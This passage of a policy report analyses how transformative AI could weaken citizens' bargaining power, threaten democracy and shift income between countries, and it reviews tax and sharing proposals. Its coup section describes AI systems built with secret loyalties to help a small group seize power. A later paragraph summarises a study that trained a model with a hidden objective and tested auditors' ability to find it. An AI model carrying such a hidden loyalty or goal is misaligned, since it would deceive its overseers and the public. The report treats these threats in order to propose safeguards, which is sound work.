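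In their model, a rich elite starts with all the political power, and the poor are a majority. The poor cannot revolt in most years, but each year there is a probability q that an event such as a war or recession gives them an opening. A revolt then always succeeds, but it destroys part of the capital and gives the poor the rest. The elite can respond to an opening by paying transfers while keeping power, or by giving the poor the vote, which lets them set taxes in every later year. Taxes have an upper limit because owners would respond to higher taxes by moving their capital into activities the government cannot tax.

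Set average income at 100. Let y be a poor person's own income, τ the highest workable tax rate, λ the poor's share of the population, μ the fraction of capital that survives a revolt, and β the weight people give next year relative to this year. Averaged over the future, each outcome gives a poor person a yearly income of:

- Revolt: 100μ/λ
- The vote: y + τ(100 − y)
- Transfers only in years when revolt threatens: y + τ(100 − y) · [1 − β(1 − q)]

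The factor in square brackets is the share of the transfers that a poor person can count on. This year's payment is certain because the threat is present, but later payments come only when the threat returns. If β is 0.95 and the threat is present one year in ten, the factor is 14.5%.

Suppose 90 poor people earn 50 a year each and ten owners earn 550 each. The highest workable tax rate is 40%, and 54% of the capital survives a revolt. Each poor person would then get 60 a year after a revolt, 70 with the vote, or about 53 with occasional transfers. If the owners offered only transfers, the poor would revolt and the owners would lose everything, so the owners give the poor the vote. Each owner then gets 370 a year instead of 550.

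If workers had openings to revolt in more than about 47% of years, occasional transfers would be enough to placate them. A well-organised working class can therefore end up with payments but no vote, because the elite knows it will have to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe and created a welfare state decades before it became a democracy. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) adds that Bismarck introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the socialist party he was competing with for workers' support.

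The British record fits the theory fairly well. Parliament gave more people the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time after unrest. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for income fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901. *Crisis without Collapse* also cites Aidt and Jensen, who found that extensions of the vote across Europe between 1820 and 1938 followed signs of a revolutionary threat.

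Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class also helped extend the vote, especially to women. Their account fits more recent cases less well. *Inequality and Regime Change* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2012) examined countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over distribution in only just over half of them. Democracy seems to have more than one source of support, so it might survive the loss of one.

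### What changes when strikes and revolts lose force

In the example, AI could cut the income people earn for themselves, and it could make revolt less likely to succeed. The table keeps average income at 100 and leaves the tax limit and the frequency of openings unchanged.

| Situation | Poor person's own income | Income after a revolt | Income with occasional transfers | Income with the vote | What happens |
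|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 50 | 60 | 53 | 70 | The elite extends the vote |
| Wages collapse, revolt is as effective as before | 5 | 60 | 11 | 43 | Even the vote does not prevent a revolt |
| Wages collapse, revolt is a third as effective | 5 | 20 | 11 | 43 | The elite extends the vote |
| Wages collapse, revolt is almost hopeless | 5 | 4 | 11 | 43 | The elite offers nothing |

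Lower wages alone make revolt more attractive, because people have less to lose. In the second row, owners could still avoid revolt by handing over some of their capital, which the tax limit does not prevent. South Korea did something like this in 1949, when it redistributed half its farmland while the government feared communism. The poor lose their bargaining power only in the last row, where machines also protect the elite from revolt.

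The order in which jobs are automated therefore matters. If office work disappears years before capable police robots arrive, people will have a motive and some means to demand lasting protection. British workers smashed machines in the Luddite riots of 1811–1816 and the Swing Riots of 1830. They did not save their jobs, but Acemoglu and Robinson count both episodes among the unrest that preceded the Reform Act of 1832.

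Those rioters did not face modern surveillance. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues on China, where local governments responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and the purchases reduced unrest.

The 2000 model assumes that nobody can take the vote away again, which makes it a poor guide to countries that are already democratic. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (1999), by the same economists, lets the elite mount a coup. In this model, inequality gives the poor a reason to demand democracy, but it also gives the rich a reason to overthrow it, because voters in a more unequal country choose higher taxes. Argentina became a democracy in 1912 and had coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

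Extending the example shows how automation could make a coup more tempting to owners. Before automation, democracy costs each owner 180 of their 550 income, or 33%. Suppose a coup would permanently cost owners some fraction of their income through strikes, sabotage and officials who refuse to cooperate. Owners gain from a coup only if that fraction is below 33%, and when workers produce half of everything, a lasting strike could easily cost more. After automation, each owner has 955 before tax, and democracy costs them 36% of it. The poor now produce less than 5% of output, so a general strike would hardly affect the owners.

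Voters might avoid a coup by asking for a lower tax. If a coup would cost owners 5% of their income, they would tolerate a tax of up to about 5.6%. Each poor person would then have about 10 a year instead of 43. Even this bargain works only if owners believe that voters will not raise the tax later, so each side has a commitment problem.

This example overstates the danger in some ways. In it, owners are a single group that cares only about money and is certain a coup will succeed. Many rich people value the rule of law, partly because it protects them from each other. Haggard and Kaufman also found that conflict between elites and the general public drove less than a third of the reversions to dictatorship between 1980 and 2000.

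### Three accounts of how people could lose influence

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes a similar loss of bargaining power without a coup. Once AI can do the work, powerful people and organisations lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, which Drago and Laine call the intelligence curse. In their scenario, companies first stop hiring juniors, then dismiss staff at higher and higher levels, until a few executives direct many AI agents. A government that gets its revenue from the profits has little financial reason to pay for schools or hospitals. Talented people without capital can no longer work their way up, so whoever holds power at the start may keep it.

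Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the people at the top could lose control too. They distinguish deliberate ways of steering society, such as voting and boycotts, from the influence people have because society can't function without them. Competition pushes companies, governments and individuals to hand tasks to AI one at a time, and each step removes some of that second kind of influence without anyone having to plan it. Elections could continue while ministers relied on AI systems to advise them on new laws, draft them and interpret existing ones.

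Kulveit and colleagues also raise a problem for every scheme in which the government supports people who have lost their wages. Taxpayers have some power over a government that needs their money. If the government instead distributes AI profits to people who have no other income, it gains power over them. It might, for example, threaten to stop paying people who protest. A basic income could therefore replace lost wages but weaken citizens' political power, unless the law leaves officials no discretion over who is paid.

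In the most extreme version of citizens losing political power, AI-run institutions would ignore everyone's interests. That would be a catastrophe, so it falls outside the scope of this report. In a milder version, which would not be catastrophic, people would live comfortably but be unable to change how their country is run.

Carvalho examines a worst case in which a small human elite keeps control and no longer needs anyone else. Even a rich medieval lord depended on peasants, a steward and a blacksmith. A future family whose robots grew its food and built its houses would depend on nobody, and it would pay little tax because it would buy and sell almost nothing. Carvalho concludes that such an elite would have no material reason to support a basic income.

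These accounts imply different policies. Drago and Laine want technology that keeps people economically useful and so preserves their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that this would only delay the loss of that power, because companies that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that did not. For Carvalho, the main task is to prevent extreme concentration of economic and political power while ordinary people still have some leverage.

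All three accounts assume that material incentives eventually outweigh laws, habits and moral beliefs. Countries whose governments rely on oil revenue provide some evidence about this assumption.

### What oil states suggest

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from outside sources, such as oil revenue, instead of from taxing its people. The resource curse is the theory that such income makes countries less democratic. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. Ross found evidence for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on security forces, and their people are slower to move into the skilled and industrial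 jobs that help citizens organise.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, though. A country with weak institutions may depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore compared countries with their own past, using data going back as far as 1800. They found that reliance on oil and minerals did not promote dictatorship in the long run, and if anything made it less likely.

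Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) reanalysed those data and found that the curse appeared only after the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had kept much of the oil profit, but governments nationalised the industry and began to collect the money themselves. If this explanation is right, the curse depends on who receives the income, and a government that owned half the AI industry would be more exposed to it than one that taxed millions of separate owners.

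The most encouraging result for rich democracies is that dependence on natural resources had no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survived. David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Roberts Clark (2014) found this in a study of 166 countries between 1816 and 2006, though they also found that dependence made dictatorships less likely to become democratic. Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei (2016) similarly found that resource windfalls made some dictatorships harsher and left democracies unchanged. The usual example is Norway, which was a stable democracy long before it found oil.

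However, a democracy that seems consolidated may not survive. In their 1999 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson listed Venezuela among the countries that had consolidated democracy. Hugo Chávez took office that year, and over the next two decades Venezuela became a dictatorship.

The comparison with AI is also limited because every oil democracy still needs its citizens' labour. Norwegians, for example, do most of the work in Norway, pay high taxes and serve in its army. Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can protect democracy, because voters can tax the oil and leave rich people's private wealth alone. That would not help if AI profits were part of that private wealth, as they are now.

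The Gulf monarchies come closer to an economy without citizens' labour. In Qatar, citizens are about a tenth of the population, and foreigners do most of the work. The state gives its citizens free health care, free education and well-paid public jobs, but in 2024 it abolished legislative elections, which it had first held in 2021. Qatar's example suggests that rulers may go on supporting people whose labour they hardly need. But the citizens depend on the rulers' goodwill, and the foreign workers, who have no political rights, receive much less.

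### How far existing welfare states support the optimists

Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, especially the old and the disabled. This could continue indefinitely, even if nobody's labour mattered. If one rich person cheats on their taxes, the others pay for a legal system that makes that person comply, and each of them goes along because the same system would punish them too if they refused.

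Pensions have survived recessions and many changes of government, and cutting them is politically dangerous because pensioners vote. This is strong evidence against the claim that people who don't produce anything always lose support. If most voters depended on transfers, they would be a larger voting bloc than pensioners are now, and any party that wanted to cut the payments would struggle to win.

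Pensions have political advantages that other transfers would lack. Most people who pay for them expect to receive one when they are old, and many have parents who rely on one. People also feel that pensioners have earned the money by working. The owner of a robot factory would not expect to need a basic income, and younger recipients might never have had a job.

Support for people whom voters consider able to work has been much less secure. In 1996 the US Congress ended poor families' entitlement to cash assistance and introduced work requirements and time limits. The number of recipients fell by more than half within five years, though a strong economy also helped many of them find jobs.

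Tax enforcement also depends on how many people pay. A government can punish one cheat among millions of taxpayers. If a few dozen people owned most of the machines, they could bargain together, and the government would depend on their cooperation. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that some shock, or a new deal among the wealthy, could end the arrangement. In their example, rich people continue to enforce rules on each other, and everyone else has no independent means of enforcement.

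The evidence from welfare states therefore supports optimism as long as elections decide who governs. If they no longer did, dependent voters would gain no extra power from being a larger majority.

### Small groups that seize power

Elections could suddenly stop mattering if a small group used AI to take over a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how this might happen. The danger would exist even if every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted, because the group would be in command of the AI.

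Anyone trying to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, and each of them can refuse. Suppose an illegal order requires 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and only five people are needed, that chance rises to about 77%. Real plots can survive a few refusals, but replacing officials and soldiers with AI still removes an informal safeguard against illegal orders.

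South Korea provides a recent example of that safeguard. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited both the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. A robot would not hesitate this way unless somebody had designed it to refuse illegal orders.

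Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main sources of danger. A head of state or company might replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person instead of to the law. Someone might build a secret loyalty into a system that others, including the armed forces, later use. A few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, persuasion or weapons development. An intelligence explosion would make this last danger more likely, because a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability.

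The analysis is speculative because nobody has yet carried out such a coup. It also covers gradual seizures of power, in which an elected leader uses AI to weaken courts, opponents and the press. These may be harder to stop because no single step is clearly a coup.

### Safeguards and who enforces them

Several safeguards will be easier to establish before an intelligence explosion than during one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power may be possible only in advance, partly because nobody yet knows who will come out ahead. Workers can also still strike.

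| Safeguard | Who enforces it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional right to an income | Courts, and officials who obey them | A large majority changes the constitution or the judges |
| Voting shares owned by citizens | The shareholders, through company law and the courts | Few people vote, or the state stops protecting ownership |
| Divided control of state AI | The legislature, the courts and separate operators | Emergency powers put every system under one office |
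| Transparency | Regulators, auditors, whistleblowers and journalists | Inspectors do not get enough access |
| AI tools for citizens and legislatures | The legislature, if it guarantees funding and access | The supplier influences the advice |

**Constitutional guarantees.** *Crisis without Collapse* lists constitutional social rights, along with the vote and automatic payments, as ways for an elite to make a promise that outlasts the threat that prompted it. Germany's constitution protects human dignity and forbids any amendment abolishing that protection. In 2010 the Constitutional Court ruled that this protection entitles everyone to a minimum income and that the government had calculated its basic benefit improperly. The government recalculated the benefit and raised it by five euros a month. The court did enforce the guarantee, but it covered only a minimum income, not a share of economic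 growth.

An ordinary law protects payments to citizens much less than a constitutional guarantee does. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* that workers have no property right to future Social Security payments, even after a lifetime of contributions. Alaska's constitution protects the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend paid from it. For payments to keep up with growth during an intelligence explosion, a constitution would have to specify who receives them and what share of output or capital income they receive.

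Courts have no soldiers or money of their own, so even a good constitutional clause depends on other people obeying their rulings. An elected majority may also be able to remove the clause. In 2010 the Hungarian party Fidesz and its ally won about 53% of the vote but two-thirds of the seats, which let them replace the constitution and add judges to the constitutional court. Requiring two successive parliaments to approve any amendment would give voters a chance to object in the election between them.

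Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) find that land and education reforms can stabilise democracy because they are hard to reverse and reduce the demand for taxes. Dispersed voting shares could do the same. Suppose the poor in the automated example already owned enough capital to receive 43 a year each. Abolishing the vote would then save each rich owner 205 a year in taxes instead of 342, unless the rich also took back the shares.

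Shares give citizens influence over companies only if the citizens vote together, and founders with special shares, like Anthropic's, could still outvote them. Transferring shares to citizens could also provoke a backlash from owners. Acemoglu and Robinson think fear of radical reform made coups more likely in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. Starting the transfer early and making it gradual would give owners less reason to resist.

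Widespread ownership does not guarantee political freedom. South Korea and Taiwan became more equal after their land reforms, and Acemoglu and Robinson think this helped their undemocratic governments last for decades.

**Divided control of state AI.** Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the heads of the companies and governments that run them. They also want several developers to supply the armed forces, so that a hidden loyalty built into one developer's AI could not affect every system. A legislature could require separate officials to approve any use of AI against the public, and let a court suspend a system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends dividing control more widely, by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving many parties access to the most advanced AI.

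A government that needs three approvals may react too slowly to an attack, and Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states to push governments towards faster, more automated decisions. It would make sense to require more approvals for domestic policing than for missile defence, which must happen within seconds and does not target the government's own people.

These rules can't work if nobody knows who can command an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and what share of GDP it earns. These figures could provide warning of a gradual loss of human influence, but a statistics office would need legal power to collect them.

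Detecting a secret loyalty is harder. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and they succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed. Regulators would therefore need the kind of access the first three teams had, and whistleblowers would need protection if a company or ministry refused to grant it.

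A legislature with 500 members cannot read millions of decisions made by government AI, but it could use its own AI to look for illegal ones. It would have to pay for its own systems and choose a different supplier from the executive's; otherwise one company could influence both branches. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building tools for advice, negotiation and collective decisions before they are urgently needed. Drago and Laine want everyone to have AI that serves its user directly.

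Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators at random from the population, as ancient Athens did for many offices. They would owe nothing to campaign donors and would represent people who live on transfers. They might have less expertise, but Carvalho thinks legislators' own expertise will matter less when AI can supply it. Ireland has used randomly chosen assemblies, but only to advise on specific issues, including the abortion law that voters changed in 2018. Legislators who vote on laws would attract more pressure and bribery than members of an advisory assembly, and those who relied heavily on AI for expertise would need a way to check its advice.

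## Sharing the gains between countries

A constitutional right to an income protects only the citizens of the country that grants it. Most of the world's people live in countries with no leading AI company, and their governments cannot easily tax or redistribute profits earned abroad. Even if these people kept all their political rights, their countries could have very little to share among them.

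### How a country can lose while the world gains

Many poor countries rely on selling labour, through garment factories, call centres and workers abroad who send wages home. In *The Missing Institution*, an essay for Windfall Trust, Yelizarova points out that companies moved production to these countries because wages there were low, and might move it back if machines became cheaper than those workers. The essay cites a PwC forecast that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world GDP by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion going to developing countries other than China.

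Growiec and colleagues write the total income of a country's residents as

Income = (1 − t)(1 − f) · rK + (1 − h) · wH + (1 − a)(1 − g) · pA + T

Here rK, wH and pA are the incomes that capital, human work and AI earn in the country. The tax rates on them are t, h and a, and T is what the government pays out. Foreigners own a fraction f of the capital and a fraction g of the AI.

Suppose a country has ten people who each earn 7 in wages, and one of them also owns all the capital, which earns 30. AI then raises output from 100 to 120. Total wages fall to 30, capital earns 50 and AI earns 40.

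| Situation | Output | Residents' income | Each worker | The owner | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 7 | 37 | 0.27 |
| After AI, residents own everything | 120 | 120 | 3 | 93 | 0.68 |
| After AI, foreigners own 80% of the capital and all the AI | 120 | 40 | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |
| The same, with a 30% tax on capital and AI income, shared equally | 120 | 64 | 5.7 | 12.7 | 0.10 |

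In the third row, output is a fifth higher than before AI, but residents have lost 60% of their income. Measured inequality has fallen because the local owner has lost even more than the workers have. A government that watched only GDP and the Gini coefficient would think things were going well.

The tax in the last row recovers 24 from foreign owners if they stay. It would collect much less if the AI ran in data centres abroad, because the profit would then be earned outside the country. The equation also leaves out what residents earn on assets abroad, which is the income a country in this position most needs.

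### When capital leaves for richer countries

*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, March 2024) is the most detailed simulation of AI's effects across the world. It divides more than 150 countries into 17 regions, each with its own taxes, birth rates and mix of skills. Companies in every region decide each year whether to use the newest automation technology, which needs more capital and less labour. In the main scenario, the labour share in the US falls ten times as fast as it otherwise would, and capital's share reaches 60% by 2060.

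In this scenario, US GDP in 2050 is 71–75% higher than it would otherwise have been, but world GDP is almost unchanged, so many other countries must be producing less. This happens because capital becomes more expensive. Suppose a machine costs 100, loses 10% of its value a year and does one worker's job. Using it costs 13 a year at an interest rate of 3% and 18 at a rate of 8%. A company that pays a worker 15 a year buys the machine only at the lower rate, while an American company that pays 60 buys it at either. American demand for machines pushes interest rates up, and people everywhere save less because they expect to be richer later. Investors then move their money out of countries where machines cost more than workers. China does not adopt the newest technology until 2046, and India and Africa also catch up more slowly. World output rises strongly only after the middle of the century.

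Chinese companies already sell AI that competes with American models, which makes the 2046 date look doubtful. The model assumes that automating each job takes a lot of capital. That may be true of robots, but the cost of running an AI model of a given ability has been falling about tenfold a year. The scenario is also slow compared with an intelligence explosion. Benzell and Ye tried to simulate a capital share of 90% or more, and found that Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa could not at first afford their planned welfare payments because so much capital had left.

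In *The Global Transition* (2026), Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye use newer population forecasts with a much lower birth rate for China. Without faster automation, the US produces 14.4% of world output in 2100 and China 14.9%. With it, the US produces 25.3% and China 16.9%. The rest of the world's share therefore falls from about 71% to 58%, although people there could still be richer because total output would be much larger.

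### Tax competition

A country that taxes machines may lose them to one that doesn't. If investors want 8% after tax wherever they build, a country with a 20% profit tax attracts only projects that earn at least 10% before tax. Projects that earn 9% go to an untaxed neighbour, and workers at home lose the jobs and wages that would have come with them.

Profits are even easier to move between countries than data centres. Suppose an AI company earns a profit of 100 in a country with a 25% tax. It transfers ownership of its model to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% tax, and the subsidiary charges it 90 to use the model. The company and its subsidiary now pay 2.5 in the first country and 4.5 in the second, a total of 7 instead of 25. Suppose the second country used to collect 2.5 by taxing local profits of 10 at 25%. If cutting its rate to 5% attracts another 200 of profit from abroad, it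 collects 10.5, while other countries lose up to 50. Each small country therefore gains by undercutting the others, even though countries collect less tax overall.

*The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) cites estimates that tax abuse costs governments $480 billion a year, including $311 billion from profit shifting by multinationals. Lower-income countries lose only $47 billion of the total, but that equals 49% of their public health budgets, while rich countries' losses equal 9% of theirs.

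Benzell and Ye simulated a basic income of $5,000 a year for everyone in the US. If the US alone raised corporate tax to pay for it, companies left and every group ended up worse off. With a VAT or a progressive income tax, the payment clearly helped the poorer three-quarters of Americans and cost 2–3% of GDP by 2050. They add that a corporate tax would work better if countries raised it together.

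There are several ways to bring some of the income back, and they differ in how much they require from the countries that have the AI companies.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | Why a leading state might accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax in the customer's country | Local customers, and the AI company if it has market power | Each customer's government | Its consent is not needed, but it can retaliate |
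| Minimum corporate tax | Large multinationals | Governments, by consensus | It loses less of its own tax base to havens |
| Public fund that owns foreign shares | The investing country's taxpayers, at first | The investing country | Its citizens sell the shares at the market price |
| Global dividend | AI companies, or governments that tax them | Unsettled | It fears a crisis, or fears losing the AI race |
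| Shared access to AI | AI companies, or governments that subsidise them | Whoever controls the models | It gains influence and future customers |

### Taxing where the customer is

A tax on sales, such as a VAT or a token tax, raises money even for countries that have no AI companies. It is harder to avoid than a tax on profits, because customers can't move to a tax haven as easily as profits can. But whether foreign owners bear any of the tax depends on competition.

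In the earlier example, a monopolist can provide a unit of AI for 20 and charges 60. If its owners live abroad and the customers' country imposes a tax of 10 per unit, the monopolist does best by raising its price only to 65. The government collects 350 and local users lose about 188, so the country gains about 162. The foreign owners lose 375. If competing companies already sold AI at cost, the price would rise by the full 10. Users would lose 750, and the government would collect only 700. So a sales tax can bring in money from abroad if the seller earns rent, but otherwise it only moves money between a country's own residents.

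Many governments have tried to collect some of that rent through digital services taxes, which apply to the sales of very large technology companies. CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* reports that about half of the European members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have introduced, announced or proposed one. In June 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that levied one, regardless of its trade deal with the US. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, the European Union refused to give way.

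It is unclear whether Trump could carry out the threat. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) notes that the US Supreme Court struck down many of his earlier tariffs in February, and that the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. But the threat is still frightening for a small exporter. A 3% tax on $2 billion of digital sales would raise $60 million. If the tariff cut a country's $10 billion of goods exports to the US by even a tenth, the country would lose $1 billion in sales. A VAT is safer because it treats local and foreign sellers alike.

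### The minimum tax and the American exemption

In 2021, more than 135 countries agreed on a reform with two parts. One would have let countries tax some of the profits that the largest multinationals make from customers there, but it has stalled. The other is a minimum tax of 15% on companies with revenue above €750 million. If a company books a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 5%, 10 is missing, and governments can collect it in this order:

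- The country where the company books the profit can charge a domestic top-up tax.
- If it doesn't, the country where the company has its headquarters can collect the money.
- If neither does, other countries where the company operates can collect it.

This removes most of the reason for a haven to charge less than 15%, since another government would collect the difference.

The US has obtained an exemption from much of this. Congress was considering a retaliatory tax, Section 899, but the Senate dropped it after the G7 countries agreed in June 2025 to exclude American companies (Mondaq, *G7 and US Treasury announce agreement on Pillar Two and Section 899*). In January 2026, the 147 countries in the OECD's tax forum accepted a similar "side by side" arrangement. Groups with American parents are exempt from the second and third steps for financial years that begin in 2026 or later, but still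 have to pay domestic top-up taxes, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). The US Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* presents this as a victory for sovereignty, on the grounds that only American minimum taxes will apply to these companies' worldwide operations.

The exemption matters a lot for AI because many leading AI companies are American. A tax haven without a domestic top-up tax can again offer them a low rate without other countries collecting the difference, although the US may collect some of it. The FACT Coalition, a US tax campaign group, says the exemption criteria copy existing American law and only the US currently qualifies. It wants Congress to bring American rules up to the OECD standard. The economist Kimberly Clausing also proposes a stronger US corporate tax that fits better with international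 action (*The future of US international corporate tax reform*).

The domestic top-up tax still raises money, but mostly for the countries where companies book their profits. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year over the longer term. A country whose people use a company's AI gets none of this money if the company books its profits in Ireland. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* describes new protection for tax incentives tied to real activity, so countries can still compete for data centres with tax breaks.

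African countries, led by Nigeria, are trying to move decisions about international tax to the United Nations, where they have more votes. Bajpai reports that negotiators are meeting in Nairobi until 10 December 2026 and should send a treaty to the General Assembly in September 2027. A separate protocol would cover cross-border services, including digital ones. Only eight countries voted against the plan for the talks, but they included the US, the UK and Japan, and the US has said it will reject the result. A treaty without the US could still be useful, because if a hundred countries introduced the same tax together, a US tariff on all of them would hurt American consumers and manufacturers much more than a tariff on one.

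### Owning shares abroad

A country can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, much as Norway's oil fund invests abroad. The shares would pay most if AI succeeded, which is also when the country's exports of labour would lose their value. This approach requires no treaty and gives investors no reason to leave.

Poor countries have little to invest. Suppose a country with an average income of $2,000 puts 2% of it, or $40 per person, into a fund that buys shares each year. If the shares earn 8% a year, the fund will hold about $580 per person after ten years. Paying out 5% of that would give each person $29 a year. If an AI boom raises the return to 30%, the fund will hold about $1,700 per person and can pay each person $85 a year, which would help but would not replace a wage.

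The fund also needs protection from its own government and foreign ones. Officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from the Malaysian state fund 1MDB, according to US prosecutors. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so a fund's assets are safest in countries its government expects to stay on good terms with. A country where the fund invests could also raise its tax on dividends paid abroad.

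### A global dividend

Yelizarova proposes a fund that would pay everyone in the world a regular dividend, starting with the poorest communities. The money could come from several places:

- AI companies could pledge part of their profits, under a stricter version of the windfall clause.
- The fund could own shares in AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers.
- AI companies could require large customers that automate many jobs to contribute in return for access to the best models.
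- Governments could pass on part of what they collect from taxes on capital or AI.

Yelizarova finds weaknesses in all of these. Companies can hide profits, shares have to be bought before their price rises, and a licence condition fails if one AI company decides not to enforce it.

A dividend of $1 a day for everyone would cost about $3 trillion a year, or 2.5% of world output. Paying it only to the poorest tenth would cost about $300 billion a year and raise their incomes by at least a third, since they live on less than about $3 a day. The windfall clause would yield nearly enough to fund this smaller dividend from a single company that earned 2% of world output. On the logarithmic measure, a dollar is worth about 55 times as much to someone with $3 a day as to someone with $60,000 a year, so starting with the poorest makes sense even if the aim is to pay everyone eventually.

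The proposal leaves open who would govern the fund. Votes in proportion to contributions, roughly the system at the International Monetary Fund, would let rich countries control it, while one vote per country might deter them from contributing. The fund's legal form also matters. Yelizarova contrasts Alaska, whose legislature can cut the dividend, with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose members receive $3,000–6,000 twice a year from casino profits under tribal law. But the tribe governs both the casino revenue and the people who receive it, and no world government exists that could enforce a similar law against the US or China.

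Yelizarova expects a crisis to persuade states to join. In 1944, after a depression and during a world war, 44 countries met at Bretton Woods and agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. If AI destroyed jobs and reduced demand, rich countries might pay to keep their customers abroad solvent. That gives them little reason to help the very poor, who buy little. The Bretton Woods countries also needed each other's workers, a reason to cooperate that AI may weaken.

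### Access to AI instead of money

A rich country or company could share the technology itself. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them from other doctors for more than a century, while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo let other carmakers use its 1959 three-point seat belt without paying royalties, and the design has since saved hundreds of thousands of lives in the US alone.

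They argue that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from technologies as important as advanced AI. They reach this conclusion in five ways, because each argument has gaps:

- **Human rights.** People have a claim to technology they need for health, food or education. This gives the poorest a strong claim, but it ends once people's basic needs are met.
- **Beneficence.** Anyone who can do enormous good at little cost should do it. There is no upper limit on this claim, but AI is expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small compared with the possible benefit.
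- **Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country, and did nothing to deserve it. Critics accept that this is unfair but deny that it creates a duty for people who did not cause it.
- **Shared knowledge.** AI companies draw on centuries of other people's discoveries and writing. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that people do not owe anything for benefits they merely receive, but AI companies actively collect this knowledge and sell what they make from it.
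- **The world economy.** Trade rules and sanctions shape people's lives without their consent, so the rules have to be fair to them.

Together these arguments make a good case that somebody owes the world's poor a share of the gains, but they do less to establish how much is owed or who must pay. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when governments fail in this duty, it passes to whoever is most able to help, which would include AI companies. They leave the design of institutions to later work, and a moral duty alone will not make a government act if it can ignore that duty.

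They favour sharing technology partly because money often fails to arrive. Foreign aid comes with conditions and distortions, and reforming institutions can take decades, whereas mobile phones fairly quickly helped people in poor countries find work, information and medical help. The cost of AI services is also falling. If it falls tenfold each year, a service that costs $100 per user today will cost $1 in two years.

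Developing countries could gain a great deal from faster access to AI. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, models what happens when countries adopt AI late. In its central scenario, the delay leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise have been by the end of the period. Adopting AI one year earlier is worth $42.6 trillion, more than a third of annual world GDP. Both figures depend on a model in which AI transforms the leading economies, and readers can change its assumptions.

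But access to AI is a poor substitute for money once AI can do all the work. A free AI adviser can help a farmer grow more maize, which is valuable as long as farming still requires human labour. An unemployed call-centre worker with the same adviser still has nothing to sell, because everybody else has the AI too. Two billion people also lack internet access. Governments may therefore do best to share AI now and build up claims on capital for later.

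Who controls access also matters. A company can withdraw a service in a political dispute, but it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. It also cannot stop criminals from misusing a downloaded model, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that some dangerous technologies should reach people only as finished services.

### What each country can bargain with

The US has the strongest position and the weakest financial reason to share. A fund like the one Senator Sanders proposes would in one respect weaken that reason further, because every American would receive part of the profits that AI companies earn abroad and would lose money if the US gave them up. China is a leading AI power and also an ally of developing countries at the UN. It was not among the eight countries that opposed the tax talks, and in 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China can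 compete with the US for influence by offering cheap access to AI, and this rivalry may spread the technology more than appeals to fairness would.

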